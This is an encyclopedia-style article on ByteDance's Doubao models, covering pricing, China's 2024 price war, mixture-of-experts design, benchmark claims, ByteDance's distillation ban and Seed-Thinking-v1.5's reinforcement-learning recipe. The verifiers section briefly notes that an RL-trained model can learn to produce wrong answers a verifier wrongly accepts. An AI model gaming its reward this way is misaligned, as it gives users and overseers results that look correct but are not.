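# ByteDance's Doubao language models, from Doubao Pro to Doubao-Seed-1.6

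## Doubao Pro and Doubao Lite: the first commercial models, 2024

Doubao (豆包, "bean bun") is a family of large language models from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a vast amount of it, and can answer questions, summarise documents or write code. Doubao is also the name of ByteDance's chatbot, a free app like ChatGPT that came out in August 2023, nine months before the models went on sale. ByteDance's Seed research team builds the models, and in 2025 its name became part of theirs, as in Doubao-Seed-1.6. Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud computing unit, sells other companies access to the models.

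Until May 2024 the models were called Yunque, Chinese for "skylark", and some English-language reports call them Skylark. Caixin's *ByteDance Enters AI Arena with Doubao, Offering Ultra-Low Cost and Versatile Applications* (2024) counts Yunque among the first AI models in China to receive algorithm registration, in 2023. ByteDance was also among the companies that opened language models to the public on 31 August that year, after Chinese authorities approved them (Fan, 2023, *Chinese tech heavyweights release new AI language models*). China Innovation Watch's *ByteDance's AI Surge* (2024) shortens the old name to "Lark", which can be confused with ByteDance's office software of the same name.

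A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. Their count is the usual rough measure of a model's size, and bigger models generally cost more to run. Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and customers pay by the token. A thousand tokens is about 750 English words. The context window is the most tokens a model can take into account at once, so a 32,000-token window holds about 24,000 English words. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. Chain of thought and reinforcement learning matter mostly for the 2025 models. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that some models write before their answer. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training shifts the model towards the answers that scored well.

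### The launch of 15 May 2024

ByteDance put the models on general sale at an event in Beijing on 15 May 2024, after testing them for about a year internally and with selected partners. This was later than Alibaba and Tencent, which had opened their models to business customers in April and September 2023, as Dong pointed out for the news site TechNode.

The South China Morning Post's *TikTok owner ByteDance launches low-cost Doubao AI models for enterprises* (2024) reports "at least eight" models, while Dong and Caixin report nine. Two of them, Doubao Pro and Doubao Lite, were general-purpose text models. The others did narrower jobs such as recognising speech, generating pictures or playing virtual characters.

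It is hard to say what separated Pro from Lite. Pro was the top of the range and Lite the entry level, and Pro could take inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, or about 96,000 English words. ByteDance gave no parameter count, and the launch coverage doesn't describe the training data or method. Tan Dai, the president of Volcano Engine, defended the lack of a parameter count by telling interviewers that the industry no longer competed on size. According to Pandaily's *ByteDance Released DouBao Large Model*, he added in the same answer that models of different sizes perform differently and naturally cost different amounts, which seems a good reason for buyers to want the parameter count.

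ByteDance disclosed some test scores in late May, after comparing nine Chinese models. Huanqiu's *豆包大模型披露评测成绩,较上一代提升19%* (2024) reports that Pro scored 76.8 overall on 11 benchmarks, 19% above the last Yunque model. The gain was about 50% on two coding benchmarks, 33% on specialist knowledge and 24% on following instructions. Because the comparison included only Chinese models, it did not show how Pro performed against OpenAI's GPT-4, then the usual point of reference.

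In June 2024, Doubao Pro was tested on FlagEval, a platform that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence runs with several universities. FlagEval relies heavily on unpublished questions, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. On questions with fixed answers, Pro scored 75.96 against 76.11 for GPT-4, which put it second among closed models. It also came second on open-ended questions, ahead of both GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4o. The Chongqing Evening News (2024) reported these results, along with a Fudan University test of 13 models on that year's university entrance exam in mathematics. Doubao did best on one of the papers, getting 74.66% of the objective questions right. The article reads like promotion and leaves out how Doubao did on any other paper. The FlagEval scores are better evidence because ByteDance did not run the test, and they put Pro about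 level with GPT-4, which was by then fifteen months old.

### What 0.0008 yuan paid for

The price drew most of the attention. Tan announced that Pro would cost 0.0008 yuan per 1,000 tokens, or 0.8 yuan (about 11 US cents) per million. One yuan bought 1.25 million tokens, which ByteDance equated with 2 million Chinese characters.

Tan called this 99.3% cheaper than the industry average. The percentage is correct if he was comparing it with 0.12 yuan per 1,000 tokens, which is 150 times 0.0008, but it is doubtful that 0.12 yuan was the average. Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Cloud triggers a fierce battle* (2024) identifies it as the price of a single model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-max with a window of about 30,000 tokens. Baidu charged the same for its flagship model, Wenxin 4.0, but much cheaper models were available. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer, had been selling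 its V2 model from 1 yuan per million tokens since 6 May. Doubao Pro was 20% cheaper than that.

A second claim, that Pro cost 99.8% less than GPT-4, has a similar weakness. It implies a GPT-4 price of about 0.4 yuan per 1,000 tokens, or about $55 per million. OpenAI released GPT-4o the same week at $5 per million input tokens. Pro still cost about 98% less than GPT-4o, but that made it about 45 times cheaper, rather than the 500 times implied by the claim.

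All of these are input prices, for the text a customer sends in. The 0.8 yuan per million tokens was the input price for Pro-32k, the version with the 32,000-token window, according to TMTPOST's *Doubao Model's Gross Margin Surges to 50%* (2025). The launch coverage did not give a price for output, the text the model writes. For the January 2025 successor, a reseller's page, OhMyGPT's *doubao-1.5-pro-32k-250115*, lists 0.80 yuan per million tokens of input and 2.00 yuan for output, and LLM Reference's *Doubao Pro 32K on Volcengine* has the same ratio in dollars. Since the input price had not changed, 2 yuan is a fair guess for the 2024 model's output price. At those rates, a customer who sent in a 10,000-token document and got back a 1,000-token summary would have paid 0.01 yuan, a fifth of it for the summary.

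LLM Reference's *Doubao Pro 128K on Volcengine* lists the long-context version at about $0.74 per million input tokens and $1.32 per million output tokens. The input price is roughly six times that of Pro-32k. The listing dates from 2026 and the launch price may have differed, but it seems that no single product ever offered both headline features of May 2024, the 128,000-token context and the 0.0008 yuan price.

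English-language coverage can also get the unit wrong. *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Starts Price War in China's Enterprise LLMs Sector* (Lv, 2024) gives the price as 0.0008 Chinese cents, which is a hundred times too low and inconsistent with the 99.3% in the same sentence.

### How ByteDance explained the price

Tan's technical explanation was that ByteDance had adjusted the model's structure to make it cheaper to run and had spread the work over many machines instead of running the model on single ones. It also scheduled different kinds of cloud work on the same hardware, presumably so that less of it stood idle. Tan argued that heavy use itself lowers the cost of each answer, too. He gave no figures for any of these claims.

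Tan said that many of the companies he met were trying out language models without knowing whether the trials would lead to anything. China Economic Review's *ByteDance enters AI arena* summarises his conclusion that prices in China were already lower than foreign ones, but still too high for customers who had to proceed by trial and error.

### The price war

DeepSeek had started the price cuts, and ByteDance's entry prompted other large companies to join. On 21 May Alibaba cut the price of Qwen-Long by 97%, to below Doubao's. Four hours later Baidu made two models free. Most of the prices below come from that month's KrASIA account, but the new price of Qwen-max comes from Disruption Banking and iFlytek's from Lim (2024), *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up*.

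| Date in 2024 | Model | Yuan per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek V2 | from 1, at launch |
| 11 May | Zhipu GLM-3-Turbo | 1, down from 5 |
| 15 May | ByteDance Doubao Pro-32k | 0.8 (input) |
| 21 May | Alibaba Qwen-Long | 0.5, down from 20 |
| 21 May | Alibaba Qwen-max | 40, down from about 120 (input) |
| 21 May | Baidu Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | free |
| 22 May | iFlytek Spark | 21 (input) |

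The largest percentage cuts were not always on the best models. The price of Qwen-max, apparently the basis for Tan's 99.3% figure, fell by two thirds but was still fifty times that of Doubao Pro. Baidu's free models were light versions of its Ernie series, and Wang and Wang (2024), in *人工智能大模型“价格战”的原因及影响分析*, an analysis from the Chinese think tank CCID, observe that the free models were mainly of this kind. ByteDance's cut stands out because it applied to its flagship model. One start-up, 01.AI, refused to join the price war and kept its newest model at 20 yuan per million tokens.

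Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, doubted that prices like these could last. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that ByteDance was the first to cut a flagship model's price to DeepSeek's level, that big companies had much higher costs than his own, and that the competition had turned into the "subsidy-burning logic of the internet era". Liang was a competitor, and he gave no figures for ByteDance's costs. In January 2025, however, Jiemian News reported, citing unnamed sources, that Doubao's gross margin had stayed positive after the cuts, though gross margin may not include training costs.

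Outsiders can't check either statement. It does seem possible to cover running costs at around 1 yuan per million tokens if the servers are busy enough, since KrASIA puts the gross margin on High-Flyer's own cluster at over 70% at peak use. ByteDance was better placed than most to keep its servers busy, because it had a large chatbot and dozens of other products. It also had a reason to accept thin margins. Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Bet Big on AI to Boost Cloud Business* (2024) describes the cuts as a way to win cloud customers, who then buy storage, computing and other services. There was also little model revenue to lose. At Baidu, AI models and other generative AI services brought in only 6.9% of cloud revenue in the first quarter of 2024.

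In 2026 Tan explained the price cuts more bluntly, telling an interviewer that models "were only worth that much at the time" (Cheng, *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices*). By 2026 the flagship, Doubao 2.1 Pro, cost 6 yuan per million input tokens and 30 yuan per million output tokens, according to Huanqiu.

### The rest of 2024

After setting the price, ByteDance updated Doubao Pro in the summer. The company said the update raised the model's overall ability by 20.3%, with the largest gains in role-play (38.3%) and language understanding (33.3%). GeekPark's *大模型落地,如何百公里加速?* (2024) reports these figures without naming the tests behind them, so they are hard to compare with other results. Another update in December improved mathematics, reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge.

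ByteDance's main new release in December was a model that could take images as well as text, and could recognise objects and the relationships between them. It cost 0.003 yuan per 1,000 tokens, nearly four times the input price of Pro-32k but 85% below what ByteDance called the industry average. The Star's *TikTok parent ByteDance intensifies China AI rivalry with 85% price cut* reports that one yuan paid for up to 284 high-definition images at that rate, which works out at a little under 1,200 tokens per image.

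ByteDance reported that daily use of its Doubao models grew from 120 billion tokens in May 2024 to over 500 billion in July and 4 trillion in December, a 33-fold increase in seven months. The Doubao chatbot had 26 million monthly users in May, when it overtook Baidu's Ernie Bot in popularity (Zhang, 2024, *TikTok-owner ByteDance takes the lead in the race*). By November it had 60 million, the most of any chatbot in China, according to the analytics service Aicpb.com.

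It is less certain how much of this growth came from the low price. In August the consultancy Gartner expected the cuts to have a very limited short-term effect on companies. Fang, Yin and colleagues (2024) explained in *中国大语言模型启动价格战,推动人工智能加速上云* that businesses had few options for deploying the models and were still at an early stage of adopting them. ByteDance's totals do not refute that forecast, because they appear to combine use by paying customers with use by ByteDance's own chatbot and more than 50 of its businesses. The only figure that isolates outside demand comes from GeekPark, which reported that the average business customer's daily use rose 22-fold in the two months after the launch, though ByteDance did not disclose the starting level.

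## Doubao-1.5-pro: a cheaper design and a claim of independence, January 2025

ByteDance released Doubao-1.5-pro, the successor to Doubao Pro, on 22 January 2025, alongside a smaller and cheaper Lite version. Two days earlier, DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that writes a long chain of thought before answering and that DeepSeek compared with OpenAI's o1. The standard Doubao-1.5-pro was not a reasoning model, and ByteDance's main claims for it concerned cost, so Mo and Goh (2025), in *TikTok owner ByteDance, DeepSeek lead Chinese push in AI reasoning*, were only partly right to treat the two releases as part of the same race. ByteDance also claimed to have trained Doubao-1.5-pro without any other model's output, at a time when people in the industry suspected DeepSeek of having trained on the output of American models.

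### How a mixture of experts works

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer works in two steps. In the attention step, each token picks up information from the tokens before it. In the feed-forward step, the model processes each token separately. The feed-forward steps usually hold most of the parameters, and a dense model uses all of them for every token.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single large feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a small network called the router gives every expert a score. The model runs only the few experts with the highest scores, multiplies each one's output by its score and adds up the results. Each MoE layer has its own router and experts. Training determines how the routers choose, so the experts rarely correspond to subjects like law or chemistry.

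A model's active parameters are the ones it uses to process a given token, and the model is "sparse" if they are a small share of the total. Each active parameter requires roughly two arithmetic operations per token. Memory use depends on the total number of parameters, because the next token may need any of the experts. The *dots.llm1 Technical Report* describes a Chinese MoE model with 142 billion parameters, of which 14 billion are active. The model needs about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 14 billion parameters, but as much memory as one with 142 billion.

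Communication also takes time, because the experts are usually spread over many chips and tokens have to travel between them. In *Comet*, a February 2025 paper in the Doubao Team's list of publications, ByteDance engineers reported that this communication took up to 47% of running time in popular models. They overlapped it with computation, which made whole models run 1.71 times as fast on average.

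### The sevenfold claim

ByteDance claimed that Doubao-1.5-pro performs as well as a dense model with seven times its active parameters. The usual factor for MoE models is about three, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Launches Doubao-1.5-pro Model with 50% Gross Margin*.

According to CW Pakistan's *ByteDance Unveils Doubao-1.5-Pro* (2025), the model uses 20 billion active parameters to match a dense model with 140 billion. The Doubao Team's own summary mentions only "smaller" active parameters, so the 20 billion figure is unconfirmed. It is plausible, though, because ByteDance Seed's *ByteDance's Latest Thinking Model, Seed-Thinking-v1.5 Technical Details Disclosed* gives 20 billion active parameters out of 200 billion for the reasoning model that followed in April. With 20 billion active parameters, Doubao-1.5-pro would need about 40 billion operations per token, against 280 billion for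 the dense model. If its total was also near 200 billion, it would need more memory than the dense model.

The factor depends heavily on which dense model is used for comparison. ByteDance also said that after pre-training (the first and longest stage of training), its MoE model could beat Llama 3.1-405B, a dense model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. With 20 billion active parameters, that would be a factor of about 20. But ByteDance and Meta used different data and methods, so much of the difference may have nothing to do with sparsity. The same caution applies to dots.llm1, which its developers rated level with the dense Qwen2.5-72B, a factor of about five. That comparison still suggests that the factor can exceed three.

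A fair test of ByteDance's figure would compare a dense model and an MoE model that the same team trained on the same data. An outsider would need both parameter counts, the computing power used to train each model, and either the models themselves or the means to train equivalents. Doubao-1.5-pro is closed, so customers can send it text but can't download it. ByteDance also did not reveal the training cost or the chips, as Marketing-Interactive's *ByteDance doubles down on AI with updated version of Doubao* points out.

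ByteDance outlined how it chose the degree of sparsity. It relied on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to a series of training runs to predict how a larger run will turn out. The measurements behind those formulas would be the next best evidence for the sevenfold claim.

### Making the model cheap to run

According to Marketing-Interactive, ByteDance said it used an "integrated train-inference design from the pre-training phase". Inference means running a finished model. Decisions made before training, such as the number and size of the model's experts, determine much of the cost of each answer. A developer who considers only quality can end up with a model too expensive to sell at 0.8 yuan per million tokens.

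CW Pakistan reports that ByteDance also handled reading the prompt separately from writing the answer, and attention separately from the feed-forward steps. A model reads a prompt by processing all its tokens together, which keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy. It writes the answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch parameters from memory again for each new token, so memory speed is often the limit. If the same machines do both, one customer's long prompt can delay another customer's answer. Separating attention from the feed-forward steps makes sense for an MoE model, because attention needs memory for a growing record of the conversation, while the feed-forward steps need memory for all the experts.

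This division also makes it easier to mix different chips. A chip with modest computing power but fast memory could still work well for generating answers. ByteDance said its servers' flexible support for low-end chips lowered its costs. This support also helped with supply, because US export controls kept the most advanced chips from Chinese companies. ByteDance did not say how much of the saving came from each measure.

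### Benchmark scores, and which model beat o1

ByteDance published results on 14 benchmarks, and unwire.hk (2025) reports three in detail: BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks; McEval, which tests coding in many programming languages; and C-Eval, a set of exam questions in Chinese.

| Benchmark | Doubao-1.5-pro | OpenAI's model | Google's Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 91.6 | 89.2 | 92.6 |
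| McEval | 70.2 | 58.7 | 67.0 |
| C-Eval | 91.8 | 76.0 | 84.3 |

unwire.hk calls the OpenAI model GPT-4, but it was probably GPT-4o, which Pandaily names as the model that Doubao beat in several categories. The article also has Doubao ahead of Gemini on BBH, which its own figures contradict. The widest lead is on C-Eval, where a Chinese company would expect to do well.

ByteDance also claimed that Doubao 1.5 Pro beat DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model that DeepSeek had released in December. Outside results are mixed. The University of Hong Kong's business school tested 36 models in Chinese, and the university's *AI Reasoning and on Chinese Tasks Takes Centre Stage* (2025) gives Doubao 1.5 Pro 96 for basic logic, against 87 for GPT-4o and 86 for DeepSeek-V3. But in mathematics, *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2025) lists Doubao behind DeepSeek-V3, at 88.6 against 94.2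 on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. That paper dates from April, so its V3 score may be for the stronger version that DeepSeek released in March.

Mo and Goh reported ByteDance's boldest claim, that Doubao-1.5-pro outperformed o1 on AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students. They wrongly described AIME as a test of responding to complex instructions. CW Pakistan also attributes the result to Doubao-1.5-pro, but it mentions a "Deep Thinking" mode and mistakes o1 for a ByteDance model.

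The model that beat o1 was almost certainly separate from the standard Doubao-1.5-Pro. Clarke (2025), in *Doubao 1.5 Pro*, names it as Doubao-1.5-Pro-AS1-Preview and adds that ByteDance expected further reinforcement learning to improve it. Clarke's article is a software vendor's blog post that elsewhere describes Doubao as a data integration tool, so it would be weak evidence alone, but the standard model's score on AIME is also too low for it to have beaten o1. *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models* lists that score as 33.3%, against 63.6% for o1-mini, the smaller version of o1, and 79.8% for R1. Neither Clarke nor the two news reports give the preview's score, so the size of its lead is unknown.

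### Prices and the 50% margin

ByteDance kept Pro-32k at its 2024 input price of 0.8 yuan per million tokens, with output at 2 yuan. Input already stored on the servers from a recent request, such as long instructions that a customer sends every time, cost 0.16 yuan. The Lite version cost 0.3 yuan for input and 0.6 yuan for output, so summarising a 10,000-token document in 1,000 tokens cost about 0.0036 yuan, roughly a third of the price on Pro-32k. Output from Pro-256k, which had a longer context window, cost much more, at 9 yuan per million tokens.

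Mo and Goh compared these prices with 16 yuan for R1 and 438 yuan for o1, and called ByteDance's pricing "even more aggressive". The comparison favors Doubao because R1 and o1 are reasoning models, while the standard Doubao-1.5-pro competed with cheaper models that answer directly.

ByteDance was apparently making money on each request. Xiao reported in *ByteDance launches Doubao-1.5 Pro, maintains positive gross margins despite low pricing* that the model had a gross margin of 50% when sold through Volcano Engine, so providing the service would have used half of the revenue. The figure comes from unnamed sources, and ByteDance had not commented on it. If the figure is right and earlier margins were lower, as Pandaily reports, the cost of running the model had fallen, since the input price had not changed. That fits ByteDance's account of a more efficient design, though it can't confirm a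 factor of seven. ByteDance's language model business as a whole was still losing money because of research and development spending.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A weaker model can improve quickly this way, because the stronger one supplies as many worked examples as the developer is willing to pay for. But the developer may break the stronger model's terms of service, and it ends up depending on a competitor for progress.

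At launch, ByteDance said it had trained Doubao-1.5-pro without data generated by any other model, according to datayuan's *Doubao large model 1.5Pro is officially released*. Clarke adds that all the data came from ByteDance's own production system. It is unclear whether "any other model" included older Doubao models. Under the policy that later became public, Seed's researchers may train on the outputs of ByteDance's own models but not on those of competitors.

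The policy apparently grew out of an early lapse. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarises an August 2026 article by Luo Yihang for the Chinese outlet Guixinren, based on anonymous sources. Luo reports that in 2023 some ByteDance engineers used text from OpenAI's GPT models in research on a smaller model. ByteDance introduced checks on access to GPT that April, and then barred GPT-generated material from its training data. Later it sampled its own models' answers and measured how closely they resembled GPT's, partly to catch data annotators who had privately used GPT to do their work.

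Some outside evidence suggests that the rule had an effect. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) measured how similar models' answers were, and how easily manipulative prompts could get a model to contradict itself about its identity. A model that claims to come from another company may have learned from that company's outputs. Most of the models showed high degrees of distillation, except Doubao, Claude and Gemini. The study appeared in the same month as the launch, so it probably tested an earlier Doubao. According to the paper, some of the prompts also involved role-play, which can make a model misstate its identity for other reasons. Similarity is an indirect measure too, since a model can pick up another's habits from AI-written text on the public web. Only the training data could show whether ByteDance's launch claim was true.

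R1 created pressure to change the policy. According to Luo, some Seed researchers thought that ByteDance had comparable talent and computing power but no language model that reasoned as well. That view is more modest than the AIME claim suggests. They proposed supplementing ByteDance's own training data with answers from leading American models. The company refused, and did so again around the turn of 2026, when American laboratories were installing Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies could not buy.

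The third dispute followed the release of Kimi K3, a strong 2026 model from the much smaller Chinese company Moonshot AI. Some researchers suggested, as a compromise, that Seed distill only from open-weight models, which ByteDance could download and run on its own servers. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, rejected this too. "We can accept being temporarily behind, but do not distill," he told the team, according to Luo. Luo reports that Seed then explicitly prohibited distillation from open-weight models, including K3, and began tracing violations with technical checks. TechNode notes that the report of Zhang's statement to Seed did not describe a companywide ban on every form of distillation.

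Reporters disagree about Zhang's motive. People close to the company told the US outlet The Information that one reason was ByteDance's difficult history with the US government over TikTok. Luo's sources gave TikTok "almost zero" weight and said that Zhang wanted Seed to learn to build frontier models by itself. Pekingnology stresses that the rule dates from 2023, before distillation became a dispute between the United States and China. But TikTok was already in trouble in Washington, so the date does not rule out a political motive. Zhang's refusal of the compromise is better evidence for Luo's version, because open-weight models carried less legal and political risk. They still carried some, since a White House official had publicly accused Moonshot of improperly using an Anthropic model to train K3, and a ByteDance model trained on K3 could have drawn the same accusation.

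## Seed-Thinking-v1.5: how ByteDance trained a reasoning model, April 2025

On 10 April 2025 ByteDance published *Seed-Thinking-v1.5* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model, with far more detail about training than it had given for Doubao Pro or Doubao-1.5-pro. A later version is titled *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025). When VentureBeat covered the report, outsiders could not yet use the model, and it was unclear whether they would ever be able to download it. ByteDance did not release the weights, but Volcano Engine began selling the model on 17 April as Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro. According to *EvaLearn* (2025), a benchmark paper, the product has the same base as Seed-Thinking-v1.5, though their later training may differ.

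ByteDance Seed claimed that the model, which uses 20 billion of its 200 billion parameters at a time, cost half as much to run as DeepSeek's R1. That is plausible, since R1 has 37 billion active parameters, but customers may not have seen the saving. The reseller OhMyGPT's page for *doubao-1.5-thinking-pro-250415* lists 4 yuan per million input tokens and 16 yuan per million output tokens. The output price is eight times the standard Pro-32k's and the same as the price reporters gave for R1 in January.

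### Problems and worked examples

ByteDance turned a base model into a reasoning model in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate 400,000 worked examples, 300,000 of which had answers that a program or another model could check. The second was reinforcement learning (RL).

To produce the worked examples, experts first got an internal ByteDance model to write good long chains of thought. The team collected only tens of these and trained a first reasoning model on them. That model then answered many more problems, a verifier discarded the wrong answers, and the rest became training examples, a procedure called rejection sampling. This method is consistent with ByteDance's claim that it does not distill from competitors, because the first examples came from its own model.

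For RL, the team started with several hundred thousand competition-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, over 80% of them mathematics, and kept about 100,000. Doubao-1.5-pro attempted each problem several times, and the team removed any that it got right every time. To find wrong answer keys, the team looked for problems where strong reasoning models agreed with one another but not with the key, and had human experts check them. *Seed1.5-Thinking* doesn't name those models, so some may have been competitors' products, though checking an answer key is not distillation in the usual sense. The team also rewrote multiple-choice questions so that the model could not guess the answer.

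Code problems came mostly from programming contests, with tests that ByteDance ran on its own servers. The team also wrote generators for 22 kinds of puzzle, such as Sudoku and mazes, and used them to produce about 10,000 puzzles, adjusting the difficulty as the model improved. ByteDance did not report how many code problems it used. The 300,000 checkable fine-tuning examples were a random sample from the RL problems, so either there were many code problems or the same problem often appeared more than once.

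Creative writing, translation and role-play have no right answer. For these, a reward model compared two responses, and its probability of preferring one became that response's score. ByteDance found that comparing pairs made training more stable than scoring each response alone, perhaps because it produced fewer extreme scores that conflicted with the verifier's.

### The two verifiers

A verifier checks whether the model's final answer matches the reference answer. Equal answers can be written differently, such as 2¹⁹ and 524288, which makes the check harder. ByteDance's first version, Seed-Verifier, is a language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and outputs yes or no. The second, Seed-Thinking-Verifier, writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. ByteDance trained it with RL too, treating each verdict as a problem with a right answer.

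The team tested both verifiers on 456 human-labelled samples, chosen because Seed-Verifier could not handle them stably. Seed-Verifier was right 82.7% of the time and the thinking verifier 99.3%, or about 79 errors against 3. On the training examples they scored over 98% and over 99%, so the usual difference was probably closer to one percentage point than seventeen. A small difference can still matter in RL, because a model that happens on a kind of wrong answer the verifier accepts will learn to give more answers of that kind. The thinking verifier also used a lot of computing power. It is unclear how much of the final training relied on it, since the paper's section on science and mathematics data mentions only Seed-Verifier.

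According to the technical report, Seed-Verifier already checked whether two answers meant the same thing. Seed-Thinking-Verifier writes out its own reasoning about whether the answers agree, so a model that reached the right number by a bad argument would apparently still get the reward. The report therefore does not support either part of ByteDance Seed's description of the upgrade as a move from matching characters to comparing reasoning line by line.

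### Why RL on long reasoning is unstable

*Seed1.5-Thinking* reports that RL on reasoning models often crashes, and that two runs can differ by as much as 10 points. Much of this instability comes from the difficulty of working out which tokens to credit, because a chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens and the verifier gives a single verdict at the end.

The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), fills the gap with a second network called the value model. At each token, the value model predicts the score that the whole answer will get. Write δ for the change in that prediction from one token to the next, with the real score replacing the prediction at the end. A token's advantage, which determines whether training makes it more or less likely, is then

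advantage = δ₁ + λδ₂ + λ²δ₃ + …

where δ₁ is the change at the token itself, δ₂ the change at the next one, and so on. The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. A low λ relies on the value model's predictions, which may be biased, while a λ near 1 relies on the real outcome, which is noisier.

The customary λ is 0.95. For a token 100 places before the end, the real score has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. Earlier tokens depend almost entirely on the value model, which was unreliable in ByteDance's experiments. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced the problem to the usual practice of starting the value model as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low marks. This inflated the advantage of early tokens, and the model's answers grew shorter until it barely reasoned.

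Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance made two changes to PPO. They trained the value model on a fixed model's answers before RL began, and they used λ = 1 for the value model's own training so that the real score reached every token at full strength. PPO's score on AIME rose from 5.6 to 49.0.

That left the λ used to train the reasoning model itself. The weights 1, λ, λ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − λ), which is roughly the number of later tokens that count. At 0.95 this is 20 tokens, however long the answer. *VAPO* (2025), another ByteDance paper, sets the sum to a fixed share α of the answer's length l instead. Solving 1/(1 − λ) = αl gives

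λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

The table shows the effect with α = 0.05, the paper's own setting.

| Answer length | λ | Later tokens that count | Weight of the final score 100 tokens before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any (fixed λ) | 0.95 | 20 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.98 | 50 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.998 | 500 | 0.82 |

Even at 0.998, almost none of the final score reaches the start of a 10,000-token answer directly, so a good value model is still essential. Seed-Thinking-v1.5 used the same formula, but ByteDance did not publish its α.

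Training can also become unstable when the model settles on one way of answering too early. Its attempts at a problem become nearly identical, and it stops discovering better ones. *DAPO* (2025), by ByteDance and Tsinghua University researchers, attributes part of this to PPO's clipping rule, which stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, usually 20%. Within that limit, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1, but one with a probability of 0.01 can only reach 0.012, even if it starts a better line of reasoning.

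The remedy, called Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit to 28%, so the rare token can rise from 0.01 to 0.0128 in one round. The gains compound, and reaching 0.5 would take about 16 rounds instead of 22. The researchers left the lower limit at 20% because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens down to zero.

### VAPO against DAPO

Seed-Thinking-v1.5 borrowed from two complete training recipes, VAPO and DAPO. VAPO keeps the value model, while DAPO instead has the language model answer each problem 16 times and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Every token in an answer then gets the same advantage, so DAPO treats good and bad steps within an answer alike.

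ByteDance compared VAPO and DAPO on AIME, using two base models. On Alibaba's Qwen-32B, VAPO reached 60% and DAPO 50%. In a shorter experiment on a ByteDance model with 150 billion parameters, VAPO reached 79% and DAPO 73%. *Seed1.5-Thinking* concludes that algorithms rank consistently across models and that the small Qwen model can stand in for larger ones in research. Two algorithms on two models are weak evidence for that, since the order would match half the time by chance.

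It is also hard to say how much each remedy contributes. In *VAPO*, removing the length-adaptive λ lowered the score from 60 to 45, and removing Clip-Higher lowered it to 46. But when *DAPO* added its techniques one at a time to a simpler method, Clip-Higher raised the score only from 36 to 38. The largest gain, from 42 to 50, came from the last addition, dynamic sampling. This technique discards any problem for which the model's answers are all right or all wrong, because identical scores don't show which answers were better.

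*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out a drawback of dynamic sampling: it discards some of the hardest problems, from which the model might have most to learn. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, all 16 attempts will fail about 72% of the time, and DAPO will then discard the problem. Criticism of VAPO has been more abstract. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) questions how well a value model can judge symbolic reasoning, but doesn't dispute the measured gains. Outsiders could test DAPO because ByteDance released its code and 17,000 training problems. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) still used both, and modified the method to give more weight to rare correct answers on hard problems.

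Many developers give a model an extra round of fine-tuning on its own correct answers before RL. ByteDance found that this made the model improve faster at first but finish lower, at 54% on AIME against 58% without it. Two runs can differ by 10 points, so a 4-point gap is weak evidence unless the team repeated the experiment, and the report does not mention repeats.

### Benchmark results

These are ByteDance's figures, in percent, for its model and three competitors.

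| Benchmark | Seed-Thinking-v1.5 | DeepSeek R1 | OpenAI o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 86.7 | 79.8 | 87.3 | 92.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 74.0 | 65.0 | 86.5 | 86.7 |
| BeyondAIME | 48.0 | 42.4 | 63.6 | 58.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 77.3 | 71.5 | 79.7 | 84.0 |
| Codeforces pass@8 (contest programming) | 55.0 | 45.0 | 67.5 | 56.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 47.0 | 49.2 | 49.3 | 63.8 |
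| ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles) | 39.9 | 18.3 | 25.8 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 12.9 | 30.1 | 13.8 | 52.9 |

The model beat R1 on six of these eight tests, but it lost to both o3-mini and Gemini on all of them except ARC-AGI. *Seed1.5-Thinking* makes the comparison with OpenAI unclear by calling the model's science score "close to o3-level" in one place and close to o3-mini-high in another. The table includes o3-mini but not the full o3, which OpenAI released six days after the report.

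Seed-Thinking-v1.5 scored 86.7 on AIME 2024. Its score was almost 13 points lower on the 2025 contest, while o3-mini's dropped by less than one. Each contest has only 30 problems, so 13 points is about four problems. Still, the 2024 problems had been public for longer, and the drop is a reason to give the newer score more weight. ByteDance considered AIME 2024 too easy to separate the best models, and commissioned BeyondAIME, a set of 100 new problems at least as hard as the hardest in AIME. By November 2026 there was little room left for improvement on AIME. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 97.7% on the 2026 contest for a model with 23 billion active parameters, only slightly more than Seed-Thinking-v1.5 has.

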